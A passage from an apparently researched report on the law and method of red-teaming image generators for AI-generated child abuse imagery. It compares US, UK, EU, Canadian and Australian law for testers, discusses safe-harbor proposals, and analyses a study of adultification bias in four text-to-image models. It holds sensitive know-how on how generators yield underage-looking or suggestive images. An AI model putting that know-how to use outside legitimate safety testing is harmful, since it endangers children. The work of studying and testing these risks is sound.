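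Congress responded in 2003 by replacing "appears to be" with "indistinguishable from" and adding section 1466A. Pfefferkorn doubts that the new wording differs meaningfully from the old, and when she wrote in early 2024, no court had ruled on whether it was constitutional. A tester with a photorealistic but non-obscene image therefore has a plausible argument that the First Amendment protects her, but she might have to make it as a defendant in a criminal trial.

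In August 2026, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit applied these precedents to AI-generated images in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026). Anderegg had allegedly used Stable Diffusion to make hundreds of explicit images of children and sent some to a minor. The government charged him under section 1466A with production, distribution, transfer to a minor and possession. The court upheld the dismissal of the possession charge. It held that *Stanley* protected his possession of the images at home and that *Free Speech Coalition* had already rejected the government's reasons for an exception.

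| | Real child | Synthetic and obscene | Synthetic and not obscene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession at home | Government may punish it | Protected in the Seventh Circuit | Protected under *Free Speech Coalition* |
| Production or distribution | Government may punish it | Government may punish it | Protected under *Free Speech Coalition* |

The protection described in the last column is for synthetic images that do not show an identifiable child. In 2002, the Supreme Court left in place the separate ban on altered pictures of real children, noting that such pictures affect those children's interests.

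The decision in Anderegg's case gives a laboratory little protection. According to the opinion, which Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces in full, *Stanley* depended on where the person kept the material, and a university server or company office is not a home. The charges of production and distribution also remain. Because a tester has to produce images before scoring them, even a researcher who works alone at home could face a production charge.

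The government conceded that Anderegg's images did not depict an actual child and that it could not link them to one. It might not concede this about another model or set of images. The ruling binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. It concerned section 1466A, so it did not decide how section 2252A applies to synthetic images.

The ruling may not last. Lee and one of the other two judges added a concurring opinion asking the Supreme Court for guidance. They pointed out that abuse images in training data might connect AI images to the market for real material, an argument the government had not raised. The law professor Mary Anne Franks considers such a request from an appeals panel uncommon, according to Clubic's *Une IA peut-elle créer des images pédocriminelles sans tomber sous le coup*. In November 2026, *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*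 (Gullon-Scott, 2026) still described the decision as protecting private possession, provided the images show no real person and never leave the house.

### How legal risk affects testing

A prosecutor might have little interest in charging a university team that took careful precautions, but the team has no guarantee of that, and the possible penalties are severe enough to deter people from testing at all.

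Pfefferkorn co-wrote a July 2025 Stanford report on AI-generated CSAM that called for a safe harbor, a legal rule protecting good-faith testers from prosecution. In *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Mithani (2025) interviewed her and others about the proposal. Pfefferkorn said red-teamers work "with one hand tied behind their backs", while offenders can try anything. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at the child-safety group Thorn, said the group would do more red-teaming and research on models if it knew which parts were legally risky.

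Thorn's engineers depend on outside partners authorized to store and review CSAM. If a detection model performs badly, the engineers have to wait for those partners to tell them what went wrong. Developers usually improve a model by repeatedly testing and changing it, so each wait slows the work.

Few companies discuss their testing publicly, so it is hard to know how much they do. Several, including Meta and Microsoft, have committed to Thorn's safety principles, which include red-teaming for AI-generated CSAM. Anthropic told Mithani that its own experts test for child sexual exploitation material, but its published commitment did not explain how. An outsider cannot tell whether a company tests by generating images or by some indirect method. The evidence that legal risk deters testing comes mainly from people in the field describing their own decisions. That makes it credible, but nobody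 has measured how many tests the law prevents.

### Proposals for a safe harbor

Arkansas's law on possessing CSAM has an exception for adversarial testing. By August 2025, 45 states had laws on AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM, according to a count by the group Enough Abuse that OpenAI cites, so state exceptions could matter to many testers. But a state can only protect people from prosecution under its own law, so a tester in Arkansas who meets every condition of the exception can still face federal charges for the same image.

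Pfefferkorn would prefer a short federal statute. Congress could model it on the REPORT Act of 2024, a narrow law that made companies preserve their CSAM reports for a full year and passed with little opposition. She also described ways for the government to act without Congress:

- The Department of Justice could publish a "comfort letter" promising not to prosecute good-faith red-teaming. It adopted a similar policy for computer security research in 2022.
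- The president could issue an executive order.
- The department could make private agreements with individual companies.

A later administration could withdraw a letter or an order, and arranging private agreements for every tester who needed one would be slow. Only a statute would give a research team reason to expect its protection to last through a long project.

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed that states protect good-faith efforts to detect and report child exploitation, conduct safety research and red-team models. It also asked federal policymakers to provide "clear protections" for red-teaming with images, in cooperation with the Department of Justice. The protection would not cover negligent, reckless or unlawful conduct.

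In the same document, OpenAI asks states to make clear that trying to generate CSAM is a crime even if the model refuses. A state that did this without adopting the safe harbor would increase the risk for red-teamers, because it would remove any doubt that a failed prompt can be an offence. OpenAI proposes both together, but a legislature may find it easier to pass a tougher criminal law than an exemption for AI companies. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that some people in Congress see protection for red-teaming as a favour to large technology companies that they think deserve punishment.

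### The case against broad immunity

An offender could claim to be testing a model. Mithani reports concern that people would pose as safety workers to take advantage of a safe harbor. Professional background would be a poor test, as Anderegg's case shows. His résumé described a software engineer with experience in AI models, and many legitimate red-teamers could describe themselves the same way.

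Testing would also create more illegal images, some of which could leak. Investigators can lose time to a synthetic image if they try to identify and rescue a child who does not exist. The judges in Anderegg's case cited NCMEC's warning about this burden. A safe harbor that required testers to destroy the images quickly would reduce the danger but make the results harder for others to verify.

The comparison with computer security is limited because a security researcher can usually demonstrate a flaw without making anything that is illegal to possess, while in a direct test of an image generator the illegal image is itself the evidence of the flaw. Lawmakers therefore have reason to demand stricter supervision here than the Department of Justice required of security researchers.

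Good faith is also difficult to check from outside. If a company decides which of its employees need to generate such images, how many they make and when the files are destroyed, the public has to trust its records. OpenAI's blueprint excludes reckless and negligent testers but does not specify who would approve a test or inspect the records afterwards.

Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to people who work for a particular AI company or have a contract with it. This would address much of the concern about impostors, because claiming to be a researcher would not be enough to qualify. It would also exclude independent academics unless the company agreed to hire them. A team like Wolfe and colleagues would need permission from the developer whose model it wanted to criticize, and the developer could refuse or insist on approving what the team published.

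## What the law allows in the United Kingdom, the European Union, Canada and Australia

Pfefferkorn's suggestion would let AI companies decide which outsiders may test their models. In the United Kingdom, Parliament has given that decision to a government minister, and the law does not require the developer's agreement. But testers cannot use the scheme until ministers write its rules. In the meantime, British law is stricter than US law, because it bans a wider range of images and has no general research defence for generating them. Canada and Australia already have defences that cover research, and the European Union lets each member state decide.

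### What makes an image "indecent" in Britain

In England and Wales, section 1 of the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to take or make an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child (anyone under 18), with a maximum sentence of ten years. A pseudo-photograph is any image that appears to be a photograph, and the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) confirms that this includes AI images. Scotland and Northern Ireland have similar offences in their own statutes.

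The law firm Holborn Adams points to section 7(8) of the Act, under which a court treats the person in a pseudo-photograph as a child if the image gives that impression. This applies even if some of the person's physical features are those of an adult, as long as the predominant impression is of a child. As in the United States, naming an adult age in the prompt does not protect the tester.

The Act does not define "indecent", so juries apply the courts' test of recognised standards of propriety. In *R v Graham-Kerr* (1988), the Court of Appeal held that a photographer's motive is irrelevant to whether a photograph is indecent. A researcher's scientific purpose therefore cannot make an image less indecent, although it may support a defence. In *R v Owen* (1988), the same court held that a jury may take the child's age into account, so a pose that is unremarkable in an adult may be indecent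 in a 14-year-old. A synthetic figure's apparent age can therefore affect both whether the image shows a child and whether it is indecent.

The US definition requires sexually explicit conduct, while the British one does not require a sexual act or nudity. Holborn Adams says an indecent pseudo-photograph may show a sexually suggestive pose. Many of the images that the classifier in the 2022 experiment labeled "sexy" would be lawful in the United States, but a British jury could find some of them indecent.

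The suggestive images that a study sets out to count therefore pose a legal risk to a British team, and the risk is greater for images that score higher for sexualization.

Images that do not look like photographs fall under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which bans possession of "prohibited images" of children, including imaginary ones. The maximum sentence is three years. Such an image must meet all of these conditions:

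- it is pornographic, meaning that someone must have made it mainly to arouse;
- it is grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene;
- it focuses on the child's genital or anal region or shows one of a list of sexual acts.

This test is much narrower than indecency, and the offence covers possession but not making. Realistic output increases the legal risk, as it does in the United States, because a realistic image falls under the wider indecency test and carries a longer sentence.

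### Why a good reason does not excuse generating an image

In British law, section 1(4) of the Protection of Children Act 1978 gives a "legitimate reason" defence to people who distribute or show indecent images, or who possess them intending to do so. The solicitor Sukhdip Randhawa lists the same defence among those available for simple possession, a separate offence under the Criminal Justice Act 1988. Neither statute extends the defence to making an image, so a research team may have a defence for possessing the images it generated but none for generating them.

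Even for possession, the defence is hard to establish. In *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), a university lecturer who had downloaded indecent images claimed he was doing research. The High Court accepted that research can be a legitimate reason, but told courts to approach the claim with scepticism and ask whether the defendant was a genuine researcher with no alternative to having the material. If an indirect design could answer the same question, a prosecutor could argue that the team had an alternative.

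The courts also read "make" broadly. In *R v Bowden* (2000), the Court of Appeal held that downloading or printing an indecent image counts as making one, because it creates a copy. On that reading, a team could also make an image by backing one up or letting a classifier save a resized version. Opening a file may count too if the computer creates a copy to display it.

The rule on knowledge gives a tester better protection. *R v Smith and Jayson* (2002) established that making must be a deliberate act by someone who knows the image is, or is likely to be, an indecent image of a child. Someone who asks an unfamiliar model for an ordinary portrait does not have that knowledge, but a team that repeats an earlier study may find it harder to deny having it. If 1% of a model's images of girls are indecent, any single image is probably lawful, but a batch of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing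 at least one that isn't. It is unclear whether a court would assess the likelihood for each image or for the whole batch.

The statute has a narrow exception for making an image. KANGS Solicitors' *Indecent Images* explains that the person must prove that making the image was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings. There are also exceptions for the intelligence agencies and for Ofcom, the regulator that enforces Britain's online safety law.

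A developer could argue that it has to generate abuse images to stop offenders from doing so. The argument is weaker for a study of bias, which uses ordinary prompts and mostly measures pictures that no offender asked for. It is also hard to show that generating the images is "necessary" when indirect tests exist. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) states that current law blocks companies from testing whether a model can produce abuse images, or exposes them to significant legal risk. The Home Office had a reason to stress the problem because it was arguing for a new power. But it is also responsible for policing, and a tester would be unwise to rely on a more generous reading of the law than the department's.

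Prosecutors can bring a case under the 1978 Act only with the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions. This makes a charge against a careful university team less likely, but it does not make the team's conduct lawful.

### New offences for generators and instructions

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 became law on 29 April 2026, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for police forces. Section 72 of the Act creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. The term covers anything made or adapted for use in creating child sexual abuse images, including a program, an electronic file or an online service.

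The government is concerned about people who train an existing model on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and sometimes sell the result. Existing law covered the images but not the models. In the factsheet, the government says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The Act's wording partly supports this, because a general-purpose model that happens to produce illegal images has not been made or adapted for that use. However, a researcher who downloads an offender's model to study it would possess a generator, and the Act has no defence for research as such.

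A researcher could try the crime-prevention defence, which is easier to meet for a generator than for an image. For a generator, she has to prove that she acted for the purpose of preventing, detecting or investigating crime, whereas for an image she has to prove that making it was necessary for that purpose. She might therefore be able to keep an offender's model lawfully and still commit an offence by running it.

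Existing law bans possession of written advice on sexually abusing children, and section 75 extends the ban to advice on creating abuse images, photographic or not. A red team's record of which prompts succeeded could fall under the extended ban. The existing offence has a legitimate-reason defence, so a team could probably justify keeping such a record securely, but publishing it would be much harder to justify.

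Neither section was in force when the Crime and Policing Act 2026 became law. The Secretary of State sets most of its commencement dates, and the official text dated 25 August 2026 still marks both sections as "prospective". A tester should check for a later commencement order before relying on that status.

British researchers cannot avoid these laws by running the model abroad. The generator offence will apply to UK nationals and UK companies anywhere in the world, and British courts can already try UK nationals for making indecent images in another country.

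### The scheme for authorised testers

The government's original bill included a narrow power to authorise tests of suspected abuse-image generators. In November 2025, it replaced this with a broader one that covers ordinary AI models, as well as extreme pornography and intimate images of adults who have not consented. The power is now in sections 111 and 112 of the Act, and the scheme has several stages:

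1. The Secretary of State drafts regulations that create the defence, after consulting the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities on matters within their powers.
2. Both Houses of Parliament approve the draft.
3. The Secretary of State authorises particular testers and may set conditions. Parliament does not vote on individual authorisations.
4. An authorised tester who faces a charge over the testing can then use the defence.

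The defence can apply to making, possessing and distributing indecent images, and to possessing prohibited images, abuse-image generators and written advice. Unlike the legitimate-reason defence, it can therefore cover every stage of a direct test, from prompting to deletion. The defence can also apply throughout the United Kingdom. The government told the House of Lords on 27 November 2025 that the Scottish Government and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice wanted to be included, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

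The Act refers only to "persons" whom the Secretary of State has authorised to test. A government press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds abuse images online and works to have them removed. The *Delegated powers memorandum* adds that the Secretary of State could authorise someone within government. Neither document rules out universities or guarantees that they would be authorised. A university team would presumably have to show that it had a legitimate need to test and could do so safely.

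Testing must aim to find out whether a technology was made or adapted to create prohibited material, or could be used to create it. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* describes the scheme as a way to check models before release. The Act does not limit testing to unreleased models, so the regulations could also cover models already in public use.

A study of bias fits this definition only partly. Measuring how often a plain prompt for a girl returns an indecent image tests whether people could use the model to create prohibited material. Comparing girls with boys, or counting suggestive but lawful images, goes beyond that test. The definition also includes activities "in connection with" testing, which may be broad enough to cover this work, but a team would be safer if its authorisation explicitly described the comparison.

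The Act leaves the conditions of authorisation to the regulations and the Secretary of State. It allows ministers to charge fees, to change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and to create criminal offences, punishable with a fine, for testers who break the rules. The Home Office wanted the power to create offences in case an authorised tester seriously breached safety conditions. The government also planned a group of experts to help design the safeguards. According to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025), the group would work on protecting sensitive data, preventing leaks and supporting researchers whom the testing might distress.

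These rules address many of the objections to broad immunity in the United States. Testers need prior authorisation, so an impostor cannot simply claim to be a researcher. Someone other than the developer checks whether testers keep to their conditions. The main drawbacks for independent researchers are that a minister can refuse them authorisation and that fees a large company would hardly notice could exclude a university team.

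The scheme also makes testing optional. A developer that prefers not to know what its model produces can choose not to apply, unless another law requires it to test.

Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026, but they only allow the Secretary of State to make regulations. The official text from August 2026 contains only this power, and there is no defence until regulations exist. In December 2026, a tester should therefore assume that she has no protection unless she can point to both regulations approved by Parliament and an authorisation covering her own study.

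### The European Union

The EU sets minimum rules for national criminal law in Directive 2011/93/EU, which binds every member state except Denmark. The directive covers "realistic images" of a child engaged in sexually explicit conduct, or of a child's sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes. This definition is closer to the US one than to the British test of indecency, so many suggestive pictures of synthetic girls fall outside it. Member states can go further, so a research team has to check the law of each country where it works.

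Member states must punish possession, access, distribution and production that are intentional and "without right". According to the directive's preamble, this phrase allows but does not require countries to provide a defence for material with a medical, scientific or similar purpose. Germany's criminal code, for example, has an exception for possession that serves only to fulfil official or professional duties. It is unclear whether testing an image generator counts as a professional duty, so a team would want a written opinion from a lawyer or prosecutor before it began.

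Another option in the directive does not suit a laboratory. A member state may choose not to punish someone who produces realistic images and keeps them solely for private use, provided that the producer used no pornographic material showing a real child or a person who appears to be a child, and that there is no risk that the images will spread. Research that a team intends to publish is hardly private use, and several people usually have access to the server. The condition on source material also raises the same problem as US law, because a tester may be unable to show that the model's training data contained no abuse images.

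If a team in one European country generates images and a partner in another scores them, sending the images may count as distribution in both countries. A defence in the first country does not protect the partner in the second.

The European Commission proposed revising the 2011 directive in February 2024, partly to deal with AI-generated images. National governments agreed their position in December 2024 and the European Parliament adopted its own in June 2025, so the two could negotiate. In mid-2026, the IWF was still urging the EU to act. Even if the EU adopts the revision soon, member states will have time to change their own laws, so national laws based on the 2011 directive will still govern a study that begins in December 2026. The Commission's text would let national authorities authorise public-interest organisations, such as hotlines, to handle abuse material. That would help people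 who analyse reports, but the text does not provide for generating images to test a model.

The EU has also amended its AI Act to ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. Companies have a strong reason to find out what their systems produce, because fines for prohibited practices are the Act's heaviest and can reach 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

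The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development on a system before release, or to systems built and used solely for scientific research. These exclusions remove only the duties in the Act, so a developer who generates an illegal image before release may comply with it and still break the criminal law of the country where she works. Neither exclusion clearly covers an outside team studying a commercial generator already on the market.

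The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, but it gives them no defence if a test produces an illegal image. A European developer can therefore have a legal duty to test for dangerous outputs while national criminal law restricts how it may test for illegal images.

### Canada

Canada's defence is the most generous of those considered here because it applies to making an image as well as keeping one and requires no prior approval. Section 163.1 of the Criminal Code covers pictures of a person who is, or is depicted as being, under 18 and engaged in explicit sexual activity, as well as pictures that mainly depict a child's sexual organs or anal region for a sexual purpose. In *R v Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the person may be imaginary. The Court read "explicit" fairly narrowly, so a clothed and merely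 suggestive figure would not normally meet the definition.

A person has a defence to any offence under the section if the act has a legitimate purpose related to the administration of justice, science, medicine, education or art, and does not pose an undue risk of harm to people under 18.

The Supreme Court of Canada explained both conditions in *R v Katigbak* (2011), in which the accused said he had collected abuse images for an art project. The Court required an objective connection between the person's actions and the stated purpose, and between that purpose and science or another protected activity, so a sincere statement of purpose is not enough. A risk of harm is undue if it is significant and the harm can be identified objectively. In Canada the defendant only has to raise a reasonable doubt, whereas a defendant relying on the British exceptions has to prove her case.

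A bias study with a written protocol could probably satisfy the first condition. The objective connection would weaken if the team generated many more images than its statistics required, or kept them after it finished scoring. On the second condition, a synthetic image poses little risk to anyone if it never leaves a secure machine, but a leak could pose a real risk because offenders can use such images to persuade children that abuse is normal. The legal defence therefore depends partly on good security.

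The weakness of the Canadian approach is that a court applies these conditions only after prosecutors have charged someone, and making an illegal image carries up to 14 years in prison. No well-known decision applies the defence to AI testing, so a university's lawyers would have to base their advice largely on general legal principles.

### Australia

Australia gives researchers more certainty if they obtain approval first. Its federal Criminal Code covers material showing a person, or a representation of a person, who is or appears to be under 18. A "sexual pose" is enough, even without sexual activity, if reasonable people would regard the depiction as offensive in all the circumstances. As in Britain, some of the suggestive images that researchers want to count could therefore be illegal.

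Section 474.24 of the Code protects conduct that is of public benefit and does not go beyond it. Research conduct qualifies only if it is necessary for, or assists, scientific, medical or educational research that the responsible minister has approved in writing. Approval from a university ethics committee does not replace the minister's. The researcher's motives are irrelevant, so a team acting in good faith without the minister's approval has no research defence. Even with approval, a team is not protected for conduct that is neither necessary for the research nor of assistance to it.

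The federal offences mostly concern material that people obtain or send over a phone or internet service, which includes images from a commercial generator. If a team runs an open model offline, the federal offences may not apply to the image, but state laws on producing and possessing such material do. New South Wales has a similar research defence, which requires written approval from the state's Attorney General. Other states have their own rules. A careful team would seek federal approval and check whether it also needs state approval, even if it runs the model on a single computer.

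### Which permission each step needs

In Canada, a team can start without approval but must justify its choices later if challenged. Australia requires approval first, which delays the start but gives the team more certainty about what it may do. A large study with a long timetable would probably do better under the Australian rule, while a small academic group unknown to any minister may find the Canadian rule easier to use.

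The table covers cases in which the image is illegal where the team works and the team has the knowledge the offence requires. The team needs much the same permission to score images by software alone as to view them, because it has to possess the files in either case.

| Where | Generate | Store | Machine-score | View |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, without the tester scheme | Proof that making the image was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or work covered by the Ofcom exception | Legitimate reason | Legitimate reason; the rule for generating also applies if the software makes a copy | Legitimate reason; the rule for generating also applies if opening the file makes a copy |
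| United Kingdom, once regulations exist | Secretary of State's authorisation | Same authorisation | Same authorisation | Same authorisation |
| EU member states | A defence in national law, which the directive allows but does not require | National defence, which may be wider than for generating | As for storing | As for storing |
| Canada | Legitimate scientific purpose and no undue risk to minors; no prior approval | Same two conditions | Same two conditions | Same two conditions |
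| Australia | Minister's written approval of the research, and state approval where state law requires it | Same approvals | Same approvals | Same approvals |
| United States (federal) | No research permission available | No research permission; a narrow defence for fewer than three images promptly destroyed or reported | As for storing | As for storing, but showing the image to a colleague forfeits the defence |

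## Rating clothing and apparent age in non-explicit images

A research team can avoid most of these permission problems by having raters score how old the person in a non-explicit image looks and how revealing the outfit is, rather than whether the image is sexual. Neither score measures sexualization directly, but if a model regularly draws one group of girls as older than another, or in more revealing clothes, it depicts the groups differently. People can confirm this by looking at the pictures, which nobody could do with the images of minors in the 2022 experiment.

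The design is safest in the United States and Canada, and riskier in Britain and Australia, where some of the higher-scoring pictures could be illegal. In any country, a team has to screen the output for explicit images before sending anything to raters.

The two questions come from research on adultification, the perception of a child as older and more sexual than her peers. *Protective Relationships, Adultification, and Sexual Risk Among Black Adolescent Girls* closely links the adultification of Black girls to objectification and cites evidence that it starts in early childhood. The age question measures whether a girl is seen as older, and the clothing question is a proxy for whether she is seen as more sexual.

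### Black and White girls at three stated ages

Jane Castleman and Aleksandra Korolova of Princeton University applied this design to four generators in *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*. They tested the model that Meta builds into its social media products and three open models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1-dev and Playground v2.5. Each prompt specified a girl's race (Black or White), her age (10, 14 or 18), one of three adjectives about her appearance, and the same type of garment. They generated 20 images for each combination, or 360 per model and 1,440 in all.

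Naming the race in the prompt greatly reduces the number of images a team has to generate. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, generated faces with eight models and found that young Black women made up an average of only 1.3%. At that rate, a team that left race out would have to generate about 4,600 images to get 60 of young Black women, the number used for each average in the Princeton experiment.

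The raters were 192 people in the United States, half of them women, a third Black and a third White. Six people rated each image. They estimated an age in years, then used five-point scales to rate how tight the outfit was, how much of the neckline and the body it covered, and how revealing it was overall. The published clothing score seems to use only the last of these ratings. Castleman and Korolova had also tried automated scoring with CLIP and a language model as judge, but neither described the images faithfully enough. Agreement among the human raters was reasonably high for all four models.

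For each model and stated age, the measure of bias is

D = (mean score for Black girls) − (mean score for White girls),

where the score is either the estimated age or the clothing rating. A positive D means that raters saw the Black girls as older or more revealingly dressed. A dagger marks differences that were significant at the 5% level after a correction for multiple comparisons.

| Measure and stated age | Meta | Playground | Stable Diffusion | FLUX |
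|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent age (years), 10 | 0.41 | 0.23 | −1.24† | −0.40 |
| Apparent age (years), 14 | 1.16† | 0.84 | −0.52 | −2.69 |
| Apparent age (years), 18 | 2.21† | 3.47† | 2.47† | −0.54 |
| Clothing (points), 10 | 0.27† | 0.51† | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Clothing (points), 14 | 0.20 | 0.71† | 0.08 | −0.16 |
| Clothing (points), 18 | 0.21 | 0.77† | 0.12 | 0.07 |

Summaries of the study usually give the largest gaps, which are 3.47 years in apparent age and 0.77 points in clothing rating for Playground, and 2.2 years and 0.27 points for Meta. Both age gaps are for a stated age of 18, so they concern young adults. At the two younger ages, the only significant age gap in the expected direction is Meta's 1.16 years at 14. The clothing evidence for children is stronger, at least with Playground, where the gap was significant at all three ages.

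A study would get a gap of 0.77 points if about three in four raters chose a rating one step higher, for instance "moderately" instead of "slightly" revealing. Meta's gap of 0.27 corresponds to about one in four. That shift is small for any single picture, but a widely used generator repeats it across a very large number of pictures.

### Two models out of four

In the paper's results, two of the four models tested, Meta and Playground, depicted Black girls as older and in more revealing clothing than White girls. Stable Diffusion and FLUX showed no consistent racial gap. The abstract attributes the gap to text-to-image models in general, which is broader than the results support.

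Even "two of four" depends on which rows a reader counts. At a stated age of 18, Stable Diffusion made Black women look 2.47 years older than White women, a larger gap than Meta's. At 10, it made Black girls look more than a year younger than White girls. These gaps offset each other when averaged over ages, but each was significant by itself, so it would be wrong to call the model unbiased about age. FLUX's gap of −2.69 years at 14 is odd because it is among the largest in the table but not significant. Either the apparent ages in those images varied enormously or the published figures contain a mistake.

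D also doesn't measure how high the scores were for both groups. A model that shows every girl in revealing clothing can have a D of zero, and a regulator who looked only at racial gaps would rate it best. At stated ages of 14 and 18, raters gave Stable Diffusion and FLUX higher clothing scores overall than Meta and Playground. Castleman and Korolova suggest that a smaller gap between groups may come at the expense of both, but with only four models, each from a different developer, this is a hypothesis. Even so, a study should publish each group's average next to the difference.

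The comparison between models is also weaker than the comparison between races. The team split each model's images into eight surveys, making 32 in total, and six raters per survey comes to exactly 192 people. So each person apparently rated images from only one model. If FLUX's raters happened to be stricter about clothing, FLUX would score higher. Each survey mixed images of Black and White girls from the same model, so strict raters would affect both groups' scores about equally.

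### What else could produce the gap

Raters can have the bias that the study is looking for. If Americans tend to see Black girls as older than they are, D will be positive even for a model that draws both groups alike. Castleman and Korolova acknowledge this. The observed gap is the sum of two parts,

D = D(model) + D(raters),

and the ratings alone cannot separate them. Comparing models helps, though. If raters brought the same tendency to every model, it drops out when one model's D is subtracted from another's. At 18, Playground's D exceeds FLUX's by about four years, and raters who behaved alike across models cannot account for that. Rater bias could still have inflated the gap for Meta or Playground, or hidden one that ran the other way.

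Judgments of clothing and apparent age also affect each other. A dress can seem more revealing on someone who looks younger, and a grown-up dress can make its wearer look older. In *Transformative truths*, a project in which Black teenage girls in the American South studied their own experience, one girl described a hairstyle that people call cute on a small child but "too grown" on a teenager. The wearer's age probably changes how people see clothing too.

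One remedy is to have different people rate the clothing and estimate age, and to hide the clothes from those estimating age. *Facial cues to age perception using three-dimensional analysis* describes a study of adult Japanese women in which researchers covered the clothing in gray and showed the faces in grayscale, so that neither clothes nor skin color would sway the estimate. In images of children, covering the clothing would also hide body proportions, which are among the better clues to a child's age.

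The image experiment compared only Black and White girls because human ratings are expensive. If Playground generates more revealing clothing for Black girls than for White girls, it might do the same for Asian and Latina girls, in which case the bias would be against all girls who aren't White. The team did include Asian and Latina girls when it tested language models, and the results differed by group. Asked to assign a suspension to one of two fictional students and a detention to the other, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave Black girls the suspension more often than White girls, by 16 percentage points. The gap was 12 points for Latina girls and zero for Asian girls. It is unknown whether image models follow the same pattern.

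### How far the prompts were from neutral

Every prompt contained an adjective about the girl's appearance, so the scores do not describe what the models return by default. One of the three adjectives was suggestive, which means that for a third of the images the user had in effect asked for a sexualized presentation. For those images, the clothing score measures how readily the model complied, which is closer to a measure of misuse than of bias. The published gaps pool all three adjectives, so a reader can't tell how large the gaps would be with only the two milder ones.

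Adjectives in a prompt also affect the apparent age of the people drawn. *Draw an Ugly Person* (2025) found that image generators drew older people as prompts emphasized ugliness, and tended to associate youth with positive words. Because the prompts used the same adjectives for Black and White girls, this effect can't create a racial gap by itself. It could if a model responds to an adjective differently depending on the race named with it, but that would be a different bias from one in ordinary portraits.

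The experiment can't show whether girls fare worse than boys unless it includes boys, and adding them would mean replacing the dress with a garment that both commonly wear, such as a school sweater or a sports shirt. Models may also draw girls younger than boys at the same stated age, in which case raters would be comparing clothes on children who seem to be of different ages. *The Digital Mirror* (2025), a study of occupational images from DALL-E 3 and Ideogram, found signs of aging in 29.8% of the men but only 15.6% of the women. A study could avoid this problem by comparing girls and boys whom raters judged to be about the same age, whatever the prompt said.

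Refusals limited which models the team could measure. Google's Imagen rejected so many requests for pictures of minors that the team had to drop it from the study, so the published results cover only generators that refused fewer requests. Meta's model refused some requests, and somewhat fewer when the prompt specified a Black girl, though that difference was not statistically significant. The team could not easily collect more images from Meta's model because they had no official API access and risked losing the access they had.

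A repeat without the adjectives and with boys added would address the 2022 experiment's question much more closely. It would probably need more than 60 images per group, because the gaps might well be smaller without the adjectives.

### When a stated 18 looks like 15.9

In one set of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, every prompt gave the age as 18 and used the suggestive adjective, but raters put the average apparent age at 15.9. The paper gives this result little space, though it matters most for anyone who wants to stay within the law.

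The set contained 40 images, 20 for each race. Across all three adjectives, the model made 18-year-old Black women look about two and a half years older than 18-year-old White women. If the gap was the same in this set, the White women looked about 14.7 on average and the Black women about 17.1. The paper reproduces two images from the set whose average age estimates were just above 18, so not every woman in the set looked underage.

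If any of these images had been explicit, the adult age in the prompt would have been a poor defence in the United States or Britain, where the law depends on apparent age.

Raters also seem to see girls with a lower stated age as younger than the prompt said. The paper reproduces eight randomly chosen images with a stated age of 10, two from each model, and raters judged the girls to be between about 4 and 8, with an average of 6.3. Eight images are too few for a firm estimate, but they suggest that "older" in the headline finding is relative. Raters may see a Black girl as older than a White girl with the same stated age and still see both as younger than that age.

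The direction can also differ by model. *Aligned Generative Models Exhibit Adultification Bias* (Castleman and Korolova, 2025), a blog post about the study, says that images from both Stable Diffusion and FLUX received lower age estimates overall. The paper says this only of Stable Diffusion and describes FLUX's subjects as much older than those of Meta or Playground. The three FLUX images it reproduces with a stated age of 18 had estimates between 22 and 27, so the blog post is probably wrong about FLUX.

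### Stated and apparent age with plain prompts

The suggestive adjective may have contributed to the 15.9, so prompts without one are a useful comparison. In *Can Text-to-Image Generative Models Accurately Depict Age?*, Novikov, Vranka and colleagues (2025) asked three models, including the same versions of FLUX and Stable Diffusion, for plain selfies of people of a stated age (10 to 78), gender and nationality (one of 212). They generated 12,960 images with each model and estimated the ages with two software packages.

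According to JAM, one of the packages, women from Stable Diffusion looked on average 1.10 years younger than their stated age, and men 0.26 years younger. Women from FLUX looked 0.66 years older than stated, and men 2.18 years older. Stable Diffusion therefore draws women too young with plain prompts as well, though by about half as much as in the set judged to be 15.9. Software judged the plain-prompt images while people judged the other set, and the two sets covered different ages, so the adjective may not explain all of the difference.

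Averages hide large errors in individual images. According to JAM, 2–3% of the images from FLUX and Stable Diffusion looked more than 11 years younger than stated. The other package, MiVOLO, rated more than 8–10% of the same FLUX images as more than 11 years off in each direction, so the measured share of dangerously young-looking images depends heavily on the software. The software also can't distinguish the generator's errors from its own. Wei and colleagues tested another age classifier and found it less accurate on photo collections that include children and adolescents. Its mistakes mostly put a face in a neighboring age group, which for young adults can mean teenagers.

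Even so, these figures allow a rough answer to a practical question: how high must the stated age be before few images look under 18? Suppose apparent age is roughly normally distributed around the stated age s plus an average error b, with a standard deviation of σ. The share of images that look under 18 is then

P = Φ((18 − s − b)/σ),

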